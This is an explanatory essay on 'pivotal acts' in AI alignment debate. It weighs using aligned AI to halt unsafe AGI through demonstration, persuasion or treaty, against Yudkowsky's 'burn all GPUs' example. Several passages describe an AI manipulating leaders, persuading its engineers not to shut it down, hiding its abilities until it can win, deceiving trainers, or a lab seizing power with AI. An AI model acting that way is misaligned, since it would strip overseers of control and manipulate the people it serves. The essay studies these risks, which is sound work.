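# Using Aligned AI to Halt Unsafe AGI by Persuasion, Demonstration or Treaty

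## What a pivotal act is, and the three peaceful candidates

In writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), a pivotal act is a single action that greatly raises humanity's chance of surviving the arrival of very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the term. In his stock example, someone uses a powerful AI to destroy the chips that everyone else would need to build another. Three other proposals are peaceful. The group with the best AI could show the world how dangerous the technology is, have its AI persuade leaders and the public to halt its development, or use the AI to negotiate and police a worldwide ban.

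### Why one safe AGI would not be enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The term is loosely defined. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, and by early September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were already talking about AGI's arrival.

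An aligned AI reliably does what its operators intend and does not pursue aims of its own against them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly defines a system as aligned with its users or designers if and only if it acts as they intend. "Aligned" therefore means only obedient, and the operators need not be decent or wise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if an AGI is strong enough to dominate humanity, aligning it gives that strength to whoever directs it, and their orders can cause a catastrophe as easily as the machine's own aims could. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee even obedience. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), as Axios reported. Every plan that uses an aligned AI for a pivotal act assumes that somebody has solved this problem.

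Even if somebody builds a safe AGI, Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022), that does not stop others from building unsafe ones. He compares it to a sponge, which is also very safe but would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. AI chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so an AGI project needs a shrinking share of the world's computing power, and weaker and weaker groups become able to run one. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and one careless group among them would be enough to do it. If the strongest actors all hold back, they only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

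The argument assumes that an unaligned AGI could kill or disempower everyone, which many people reject. Those who reject it have no reason to want a pivotal act. For those who accept it, the next question is how much time the first group to build AGI would have to act.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated alignment in writing in September 2021 (Richard Ngo is an AI researcher, and was the more hopeful of the two), Yudkowsky guessed that in the best case there would be a window of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI. The gaps between today's AI developers fall in the lower half of that range:

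- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025.
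- Between countries the picture changes by the season. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted a China specialist in September who called the American lead "narrow and fragile". Ten weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

These figures measure gaps between products on tests, and the gap between two AGI projects could be quite different. A leading project might pull further ahead if its AI speeds up its research. Still, the figures are no evidence that it would be a comfortable ten years ahead.

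The followers also look unlikely to stop on their own. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a request for Washington's help with a slowdown plan. The text, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories conceded that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Governments reason the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent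 said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause."

### The acute risk period

Alignment writers use "acute risk period" to mean the time during which some actor could build an AGI that destroys or disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry, has a wider definition that includes nuclear war and runs until humanity has spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. The narrower definition is the useful one for discussing pivotal acts. Under either definition, the period continues after the first safe AGI is built, though somebody then has a tool for ending it.

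MIRI (2017) reached that conclusion by working backward from a good future. Nobody knows yet what the best long-run future looks like, and people who rushed to lock one in would probably get it badly wrong, so humanity needs a long stable period to work it out. That period cannot begin while any of several groups might end the world next year, so the acute risk period has to end first. MIRI expected this to require new technology, and thought the most likely way to get it in time was an AGI that carries out a small set of science and engineering tasks. Its nearest target was therefore a "minimal aligned AGI", a system that is fully aligned but has only the abilities the job requires, because each further ability makes alignment harder. The group that built it would also need a large enough lead to spend time on safety.

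The decisive step in this chain is an engineering project, which doesn't require any government to change its mind. MIRI later largely gave up on this plan. In January 2024 it announced that it had lost hope of a technical solution in time, that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected, and that its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It called this new plan very unlikely to succeed, though less unlikely than the others it knew of. The three peaceful candidates would use aligned AI, as in the 2017 plan, to pursue the political goal of the 2024 plan.

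### The definition, and why Yudkowsky guards it

Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later" in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a site that hosted explanations of alignment ideas. He calls this a guarded term, meaning that people will have a strong motive to stretch its definition but should not.

The motive arises when somebody shows that a favorite project matters less than its backers thought. The backers then tend to argue that it is still relevant somehow. Yudkowsky's example is an AI sealed up so tightly that it can output only proofs of mathematical theorems chosen in advance, which a simple program then checks. Such a machine might well be safe, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. A defender could say that the machine would help alignment research by advancing mathematics. Yudkowsky answers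 that this help would be one contribution among many and would not change the overall situation. Arbital accordingly lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with a cure for cancer, among the events that do not qualify. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. The result was historic, but it did not prevent anyone from building unsafe AGI.

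He contrasts the theorem prover with an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies would still have to solve alignment and might fail, so this would not save the world by itself. But each copy could do more than eight hundred years of work for every month its rivals had. The event would entirely change the best strategy, which is the kind of change the definition describes.

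A deck of cards illustrates the same point. Most of the cards are ordinary AI systems, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. The dealer keeps turning cards until an ace comes up or some other card stops the deal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the deal continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that makes the dealer 1% slower is far from pivotal.

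There is also a joker that permanently keeps every ace from appearing. Yudkowsky counts it as enormously significant but not necessarily good. A permanent ban would be the joker, and MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, says that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. A ban that simply lapsed after five years would leave all the aces in the deck. To count as pivotal, a ban has to last until something else, such as a solution to alignment, improves the odds.

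The guard raises another problem for the peaceful candidates. Arbital's example of a pool of general goodness, to which almost any project can claim to contribute, is "friendliness of nations toward each other". A slightly better informed public, or a slightly warmer relationship between Washington and Beijing, looks very much like the card that slows the dealer by 1%. But the same entry lists a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case. A treaty with real enforcement would fall somewhere near that line, while a campaign that shifts opinion polls would fall well short of it unless it led to such a treaty.

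The meaning of "pivotal" changed in late 2021, so older texts may use it in a broader sense. Until then it also covered disasters, so building an AI that seized the universe counted as a pivotal event. Researchers had no precise word for the good events alone, so they began calling the disasters "existential catastrophes" and kept "pivotal act" for good outcomes. The term spread quickly at about the same time, when MIRI published its 2021 conversations, and according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition. In current use, a pivotal act is roughly an action, usually one that uses AI, that by itself greatly raises the chance of getting through the acute risk period, though people tend to leave out the "by itself" condition.

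Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train AI. In the fuller version, self-replicating nanomachines melt every one of them. He does not propose doing this. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, and says he chose it because all the real ones he knows of are politically unacceptable to discuss. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who thinks the whole approach is mistaken and harmful, summarized it in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022) as an aligned AGI team forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects, "even if nonviolently", which leaves room for the peaceful candidates below.

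### Three candidates that destroy nothing

*Demonstration* means showing people direct evidence of what an AI can do, or of how it misbehaves, to change their beliefs about the danger. For example, a developer well ahead of its rivals might invite officials from several governments into a secure facility to watch its AI break into a replica of a national power grid, and the officials might then go home and ban the technology. A smaller version of this has already happened. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and Axios credits the disclosure with pushing the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. The AI on display need not be aligned, and one that visibly deceives its operators might be more convincing. Unlike melting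 the chips, which would take away everyone's means of building AGI, a demonstration works only if the chips' owners decide to switch them off.

Under *persuasion*, the AI itself talks with millions of voters, and at much greater length with the leaders of the United States and China, answering each objection until they back a ban. The strong form of the proposal needs superhuman persuasion, the ability to change minds more effectively than the best human persuaders. The AI's methods could range from patient, honest argument to manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of giving them reasons. Unlike an AI that overrides opponents by destroying hardware, a persuading AI has to win them over, and they can later change their minds again.

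A *treaty* is the most institutional of the three. Suppose that the United States and China would each accept a ban if they could be sure that the other was keeping it. An AI system that both have inspected and trust looks for terms both can accept and drafts the text. Afterward it reads the records of chip factories and data centers and flags any forbidden training run. Drafts of such a treaty already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt mainly on the ground that developers will probably build superintelligence before anyone can align it, and adds that a halt would help against misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability. These further reasons could matter in a negotiation, since a government that finds extinction far-fetched may still worry about the other risks. Under a treaty the hardware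 stays with its owners, and their consent and the inspections prevent the unsafe training that the nanomachines would have prevented.

In practice, demonstration, persuasion and treaty would probably be stages of one plan. Demonstrations would supply evidence, persuasion would bring it to decision-makers, and they would sign a treaty. Only the treaty would directly restrain anyone. Demonstration and persuasion work only if someone else then decides to act, so they fit awkwardly with the concept of a pivotal act, which depends on what an action achieves by itself.

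### Where the views part

Yudkowsky thinks nothing of this kind can work, because any AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop the next project. Others reply that no single act is needed, since many people and institutions acting separately could bring about an equally large change, a "pivotal process". Still others hope to use AI systems as negotiators and inspectors.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. One question is how persuasive AI is, and whether it can persuade a head of government, who has advisers and rivals, as well as it persuades strangers in experiments. Another is whether the alarming disclosures of the past few years changed any important policy. A rival state also has reason to distrust a warning from the leading company or country, which would benefit if everyone else stopped. Even a government that believed the warning might race for fear that its rival would,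 and Bessent's argument for racing does not depend on thinking AI safe. If fear of cheating is the obstacle, much depends on whether AI can help detect cheating, and on whether all of this can happen in the months the leader may have.

The last disagreement is moral. If honest argument were too slow but manipulation were fast enough, the group that has the AI would need to decide whether manipulating people to save them is acceptable.

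## The view that changing minds cannot be a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's case against the peaceful candidates rests mostly on one numbered point in *AGI Ruin*. People kept asking him why the first careful group couldn't protect the world with a weak pivotal act, meaning something modest that requires only an AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky answers that there are no such acts and no reason to expect any.

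### Why weak AI would not be enough

Rival developers will resist any group that tries to stop them, and they are roughly as capable as that group. If the group could stop them without AI, it could do so today. Otherwise, it needs an AI that works out things its operators were nowhere near working out themselves. An AI like that can do enormous harm if it has the wrong aims, so it is no longer weak enough to be safe. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which stays under control only as long as the safeguards in its design keep working. Somebody therefore has to align it, which is the hard problem people hoped to avoid by choosing a weak act.

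Yudkowsky argues that a developer cannot train an AI for one useful job and leave it incompetent at everything else, because skills carry over. His example is that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. The record since 2022 is mixed. Developers spend billions of dollars training models for particular jobs, and the models improve faster at those jobs than at others, so skills carry over less than his example suggests. But a model that gets better at writing software for customers also gets better at writing the software that goes into the next AI. Practice would not make the AI reliable either. An AI can play millions of games of Go against itself, but people would notice if it repeatedly tried and failed to stop every AI project in the world.

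Yudkowsky's example of a weak act is a case of persuasion in which somebody sets GPT-4 (which OpenAI had not yet released) loose on Twitter, where it gives scientifically literate arguments about everything. He says this would be cool but would no more stop Facebook's AI lab than the sponge would. He adds that if somebody did stop Facebook, an open-source group would destroy the world a year later.

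All this is more of a challenge than a proof. Yudkowsky's main evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one.

### Three tests for the peaceful candidates

Together with Arbital's definition, the argument yields three questions that a skeptic can put to any proposed pivotal act:

- Does it change the game, or does it only add to a common pool of good influences?
- Does it need AI at all? If it doesn't, people could do it now, and something other than a lack of AI must be holding them back.
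- Does it stop the last developer as well as the first?

A frightening demonstration is one more contribution of the same kind as earlier test results, warnings from famous scientists, news coverage and lobbying. It might persuade a government that was already close to acting, but most of the credit would then belong to whatever had brought the government that close.

Yudkowsky overlooks a reason that demonstration needs AI. He treats AI as a source of cleverness, but in a demonstration the AI is the exhibit. Even a clever presenter could not have shown officials an AI breaking into a replica of a power grid in 2015, because no such AI existed. This is a good reason to wait for AI, and the AI does not have to outwit anybody, although a more alarming exhibit is also more dangerous to keep. Demonstration still fails because it does not stop every developer. Officials who saw it may act, but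 a developer who never saw it, or who saw it and wanted such an AI, will carry on.

Ordinary persuasion does worse. Better public debate goes into the pool. Human campaigners can make the same arguments without AI, so AI mostly adds volume, such as an hour of patient conversation with every voter, which no human campaign could provide. That would matter a lot if governments were holding back for lack of arguments, but the skeptics doubt that they are. Persuasion also works worst on the people it most needs to reach, because anyone still building AGI after everyone else has been persuaded to stop is someone the arguments did not move.

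A treaty with real enforcement would be a pivotal act, or close to one. It is doubtful that such a treaty would need AI, since governments negotiated arms treaties long before AI could help them. Whether it would stop the last developer depends on its terms. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a treaty that limited the largest training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving would gradually become less effective. He probably overstated how quickly this would happen. Training a leading model has become far more expensive since 2022, and making the chips requires a great many people to cooperate, so determined governments could hold back the last developer for much longer than the two years he allowed.

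Defenders of peaceful methods mostly object to the first question. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch replies that ordinary politics can reach a pivotal outcome. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replies that weaker AI can lower the risk in many less dramatic ways. If they are right, one contribution among many can be worth making even if it is not a pivotal act.

### The dilemma of mild and strong persuasion

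The Twitter bot is a weak version of the proposal. Supporters could suggest a much stronger one, an AI persuasive enough to win over every government that matters. This version would drastically change the situation and would certainly need AI. If those governments then forced everyone else to stop, the plan would stop the last developer too.

On this view, persuasion strong enough to halt unsafe AGI is a way of taking power, even if it involves no physical destruction. The AI would have to win over at least the US and Chinese governments, against the advice of generals and of companies with a lot of money at stake, and then keep winning over their successors. Anyone whose AI can settle what both governments believe about this question can also settle what they believe about others. In the discussion under Critch's *Pivotal act intentions*, one reader suggested AI-driven propaganda as a pivotal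 act that need not anger the world's governments. Another replied that any real pivotal act, including very powerful propaganda, would in effect turn the AI team into a world government.

An AI that persuades leaders would also be hard to make safe. To persuade a head of government, it has to work out what frightens that person, whose advice they trust and how they will interpret a given sentence. That takes a detailed model of a human mind, which alignment writers regard as a hazard in itself. Arbital describes an AI that can build molecular machines even though its designers keep it from modeling minds in any great detail. An AI for melting chips could therefore be easier to make safe than one for persuading presidents.

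*AGI Ruin* lists the kinds of system that people must get right on the first try because nobody would survive a failure to try again. One of them is an AI "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" that has any two-way contact with people. If it can persuade a skeptical president to close down an industry, it can probably persuade its engineers, who would be reading its output all day, not to shut it down. They would also struggle to check its plan, because a campaign of persuasion depends on how thousands of people react to one another over several months. Engineers can study a machine's design before they switch it on, though that might take them years.

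So mild persuasion is too weak, and strong persuasion is both a seizure of power and a serious alignment problem. But there may be something in between. Suppose the leaders of both countries already half believe that AGI could kill everyone, and lack only a clear explanation and good answers to their advisers. Honest argument, somewhat better than a human expert's, might then be enough. A skeptic could correctly object that this would not meet the definition of a pivotal act, because most of the persuading had already happened, but that doesn't matter to someone who just wants the ban. The size of this middle ground depends on how far governments are from a ban, and on how persuasive AI can be while it is still safe, which experiments have begun to measure.

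The charge that the AI would be seizing power also assumes that it overrides people's judgment. If a ban is in each government's interest, an AI could in principle persuade them just by giving good reasons. A version of Yudkowsky's argument still applies, because people can already give those reasons.

### The gain-of-function comparison

Critch suggested in *Pivotal act intentions* that a company would develop surprising abilities on its way to AGI. It could show these to neutral, influential outsiders, who would then help to bring in regulation. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease.

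Wentworth pointed out that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating gain-of-function research and plenty of frightening demonstrations of what it could do, and still had not banned it. He asked how, then, a demonstration of AI would lead the world's governments to prevent dangerous AI together. He thought AI was the harder case, because everyone knows what a plague looks like, while the worst problems with AI are hard to notice, and because there is no giant economic incentive to make viruses deadlier. Yudkowsky made the comparison a challenge: "Go get gain-of-function banned, even, that should be vastly simpler." After that, he said, they could talk about the harder thing.

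The danger was known. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how, in early 2012, US officials gave the virologist Michael Imperiale drafts of two papers in a Maryland conference room. The papers reported attempts to alter a lethal bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread among humans. A foreign government considered one draft too risky to send by post or email. The US officials who had funded the work called it vital for preparing for a pandemic, while some scientists feared that it could start one. The US government responded over the next five years with several rounds of rules for reviewing such research.

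Since Wentworth wrote, the United States has gone further. In May 2024 the White House widened the range of experiments that need special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the rules were narrower than those proposed a year earlier. In 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work and called for a new policy. The White House missed its deadline for the policy, and a geneticist who had reviewed the drafts for the government told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

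The new rules finally came on July 20, 2026, as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They prohibit federal funding for any experiment that is likely enough to produce one of seven results and could do serious harm to society. The seven include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The government planned to implement it in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

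This does weaken Wentworth's argument, though less than the word "prohibition" suggests. Anyone who concluded from the situation in 2022 that governments will never prohibit a dangerous line of research has to qualify that conclusion slightly.

The policy only withholds federal money. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by Americans would take a new law, and the policy only encourages other countries to stop. So it would not stop the last developer. A similar policy for AI would achieve even less, because private companies pay for most of the leading AI projects.

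The policy's history is no more encouraging for demonstrations. The policy came fourteen years after the bird flu papers, while the leader in an AGI race may have months. Science attributes the 2024 rules to the COVID-19 pandemic and to worries about American-funded virus experiments in Wuhan. Scientists still disagree about where that virus came from, but millions of people had died by then. The case is therefore better evidence that a disaster can move a government than that a warning like the papers can. The policy also may not last. It replaced one that was only two years old, and officials have to review it at least every four years.

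Some of the delay had causes that may not apply to AI. Analysts at CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy center, judged that gain-of-function research is hard to regulate because medicine relies on the same methods and researchers cannot always predict whether an experiment will make a pathogen more dangerous. Complaints about the new policy are similar. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. AI is just as useful and its dangerous abilities are just as hard to predict, but a huge data center is easier to find than a flask. A single comparison also can't show that demonstrations never lead to bans.

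### Whether a threat to the state would be different

One reader of the exchange suggested that AI could be easier to ban because it could threaten the state itself, whereas a dangerous virus mainly threatens people. States have a strong interest in their own survival, and somebody might convincingly demonstrate that an AI could overthrow a government. Another reader objected that the difference is one of degree, since COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and a deadlier disease would do worse.

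Officials would surely pay attention to such a demonstration, but it is less clear what they would do next. An AI that can overthrow one government can overthrow its rivals as well, so it is a much more tempting weapon than a flu virus, which would come back to infect the country that released it. A third reader expected the nearest state to seize any project that revealed it had AGI. A government would have reason to ban the technology only if it believed that it could not control the AI either, so the demonstration has to show an AI that disobeys its own operators. Showing only that the AI is powerful could make governments want it for themselves.

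### Why MIRI asks for a ban now

The institute Yudkowsky founded now spends its effort on changing minds, which is consistent with his argument. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, says that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will save humanity. Yudkowsky argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not achieve anything decisive that people couldn't already attempt without it. He did not argue that a ban would be useless. If persuading governments does not need AI, it makes sense to start persuading them.

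MIRI came to this position after the research program it began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, according to Bourgon (2024), *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In a fall 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers, the median guess was that AGI would arrive in nine years, which they thought was too little time to learn how to align it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then led the institute with him, had come to believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They would rather people first find ways to make humans smarter, and leave alignment to those smarter humans. Someone who believes this has no use for a plan that begins with an aligned AI. Waiting for one would also mean letting developers approach the most dangerous stage before anybody tried to stop them.

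MIRI also found some hope in politics that year. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. None of this stopped a training run, and by the skeptics' own tests it belongs in the pool, but Bourgon presents it as a reason to think governments might act.

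MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand AI far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless users. It has since drafted a treaty. If governments aren't ready for a halt, MIRI asks them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide to. This would be useful even if it took a disaster to persuade them to act, as it seems to have done with gain-of-function research.

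One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change, arguing in a note to the update that research was still what the institute did best, and that well-grounded technical arguments aimed at regulators and laboratories would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical work, an outcome that would leave the world with neither a ban nor an aligned AI.

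## The view that evidence and open argument can do the work, through many actors

Critch and Christiano share Yudkowsky's fear that powerful AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. They disagree with him about whether the first group to build a safe AGI has to single-handedly stop everyone else from building unsafe AGI.

### Critch's argument

In the first of two posts from 2022, Critch accepts most of the case for a forcible pivotal act, including the point that one safe AGI would not keep other projects from building unsafe ones. He rejects the conclusion that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware. He would change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the argument's warning about what will happen if those projects continue. This removes the reason for the conclusion. If stopping the other projects is the world's job, the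 group with the AGI is only one of many that could help, and it is an odd choice of enforcer.

Critch's alternative begins before anyone has AGI. A company working toward AGI will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can show them to influential, neutral outsiders who had thought such abilities impossible or had seen no reason to worry about them. Some will change their minds and help to bring in regulation. The company then doesn't have to do all the work or make all the judgments about what to forbid. Its AI also doesn't have to be strong enough to defeat anyone, because the regulators supply the power. This is how Critch hopes to get around Yudkowsky's objection to weak acts.

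The first part of the prediction has held up well. Surprising abilities did arrive before AGI, and at least one developer, Anthropic, disclosed some of them. The weak part is the outsiders' response, which Wentworth targeted with his comparison to gain-of-function research. Critch is hopeful in a later comment, arguing that as the technology gets scarier, people find disasters easier to imagine and become more open to arguments about them. He concludes that anyone who has decided some group will never care should try again before turning to "invasive pivotal acts". Another commenter had noticed that software engineers who heard about the newest models of 2022 now instinctively saw AI as dangerous and knew they needed a plan, though they didn't have one. The same commenter thought that a shock doesn't make political actors smarter and may only change their priorities, so it helps most when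 somebody already has a plan.

### Why merely planning to use force does harm

Critch thinks a plan to shut down rivals by force does damage years before anyone could carry it out. Employees change jobs, so the rivals would hear of the plan. They would fear for their property and their safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. A frightened rival has a strong reason to reach AGI first and will take more risks to get there.

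The plan would also be bad for the lab that made it. The lab would need recruits who were comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary, and as the team grew, they would have less and less reason to trust one another. The chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for their own idea of the greater good. If the lab did get a powerful AI first, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anybody could stop them, and that pressure would make them worse at checking whether the AI was deceiving them.

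The extra harm from a lab's plan to destroy its rivals' computers depends on how hard the rivals would race anyway. Washington and Beijing are racing even though no lab has announced such a plan, so the extra harm between governments may be modest. It would be greater between companies. Employees of competing labs signed a joint statement on slowing down, and they would probably not have signed it if one of those labs had been preparing to destroy the others' computers.

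A lab's intentions matter to its rivals because they have to react to what the lab's people are saying years before the AGI exists, and they cannot know what it will advise. A commenter on Critch's second post argued that intentions hardly matter, because a lab with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do and take its advice. That may be true once the AGI exists.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan this.

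### Where showing ends and forcing begins

Critch uses "forcibly" to mean by any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or "public communication norms". This includes hacking into a competitor or sending tiny robots to wreck its chips, but not showing evidence to outsiders. It also includes "social sabotage", in which an AI generates mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means. Much of what people propose as AI persuasion therefore counts as forcible, even if nobody gets hurt and a legislature makes the final decision.

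He doesn't say which communication norms he means. A plausible reading is that they distinguish sharing evidence from campaigning. Outsiders who examine evidence may decide that the company is wrong, but in a campaign the company has already chosen the conclusion, and the AI produces whatever will move the audience toward it. On this reading, an AI could patiently answer a senator's questions but not write a million articles attacking a competitor. It's less clear whether it could give honest arguments to every voter in the country. Whether such a campaign could be justified even if it broke the norms is a separate moral question.

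The last forcible method Critch lists is the threat, in which a developer demonstrates a powerful weapon and then bargains with its competitors to shut down "or else". If a company shows officials its AI breaking into a replica of a power grid, the demonstration is evidence as long as the company leaves the decision to them, but it becomes a threat if the company adds that its rivals had better stop. Officials from a rival country might not see much difference, since the company keeps the AI in both cases.

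### Pivotal processes, and Yudkowsky's reply

Critch still wants a very large change. In his second post, he uses "pivotal outcome" to mean a change that would put humanity on a safe path. He calls it a pivotal act if one institution imposes the change, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each bring about part of it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a worldwide network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters while various governments install them in their own territory. He offers this as a placeholder and says it would need much more detail before it could make the world safe.

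Critch quotes Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts and agrees with it, but draws a different lesson. If any single act big enough to work is also dangerous, nobody should try to achieve the whole change with one act. A process can make the change piece by piece. It doesn't alarm everyone with the prospect of one lab remaking the world, and it doesn't require a staff of would-be saboteurs. Critch expects the coordination to be very difficult and doesn't promise that humanity will manage it.

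Yudkowsky replied in the first comment, asking who would run the emitters and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence they would use on countries that refused, and whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who stood in the way. He explained that he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote, adding that nobody could tell whether Critch had a milder proposal until Critch made a more definite one.

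This is a good objection to the immune system. A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems filled in some details that made the idea look worse. The pulse emitters would probably need explosives, so the network would amount to a set of missiles. The software that decided when to fire would have to read network traffic that a rogue AI could write. If the software concluded that the AI was in Russia or China, somebody would have to launch a weapon into that country.

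The objection is weaker against the idea of a process, because there are better examples of one. An enforced treaty like the one MIRI has since drafted is a process by Critch's definition, since many states would sign it and each would apply it at home. It is also specific enough for people to judge how frightening it is. It would need inspectors and a way to respond to a state that turned them away, so Yudkowsky's question about violence applies to it too. But governments would be the ones using force, under rules they had published beforehand.

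Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable, in case humanity needed one. He also worried that a plan with many steps and many actors can fail in more places and is harder to check. He noted that calling an action "safer" can mean either that it is less likely to cause a disaster or that a disaster is less likely to follow it. Early in the pandemic, US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests, which prevented harm from faulty tests but left the country without testing. Similarly, an AGI project that must get everyone's agreement is less likely to destroy the world itself, but a careless project may overtake it while it waits.

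Bensinger gave a 2 to 5% chance that, if the future is saved, a pivotal process will have saved it. Another commenter gave nearly the same odds to acts that someone plans as pivotal. Much of their disagreement comes from what each expects of AI progress. If AI improves smoothly, there will be many occasions to intervene, and small changes can add up. If it suddenly jumps, any restraint must already be in place or be very strong.

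Readers of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* had a similar argument. One thought that the forces pushing toward safety could grow strong enough without any recognizably major event, partly because aligned systems work better and developers will want them anyway. The reply was that a general rule such as "heroism never makes a big difference" doesn't help anyone predict its exceptions, and AGI may be one. Progress since 2022 has come in frequent steps, which so far favors the gradual view, though the steps help only if somebody uses the time between them.

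A process of open argument would also have to finish before AGI spread. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that without a pivotal act, many people will come to own AGIs that can improve themselves, and that whoever attacks first will then probably win. Even owners who want peace would therefore have reason to fear one another.

### Christiano's three ways to lower the risk

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to *AGI Ruin*, calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI can lower the risk by advancing alignment research and by "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI". It can also use up the "free energy" (roughly, the world's unguarded resources and unexploited opportunities) that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Each of these can remove part of the risk, so none has to be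 decisive.

In Critch's version of a demonstration, people are shown the AI itself, whereas Christiano's aligned AI would gather evidence about other systems. Christiano doesn't explain how, but the AI could presumably design experiments that catch a misaligned model deceiving its trainers. That would partly answer the objection that people could do all this without AI, because detecting deception by a very capable AI may take another very capable AI.

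Christiano also expects that there will be evidence to show, because developers train AI to do impressive things and training weeds out systems that don't. Before an AI can build molecular machines, he argues, there should be others that can do something slightly less impressive. Yudkowsky, by contrast, often imagines AI systems that conceal their abilities until they can win. Christiano also thinks that AI could become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at persuasion, since developers will mostly be training it for research. An AI could then be very useful for alignment without being highly skilled at manipulating people.

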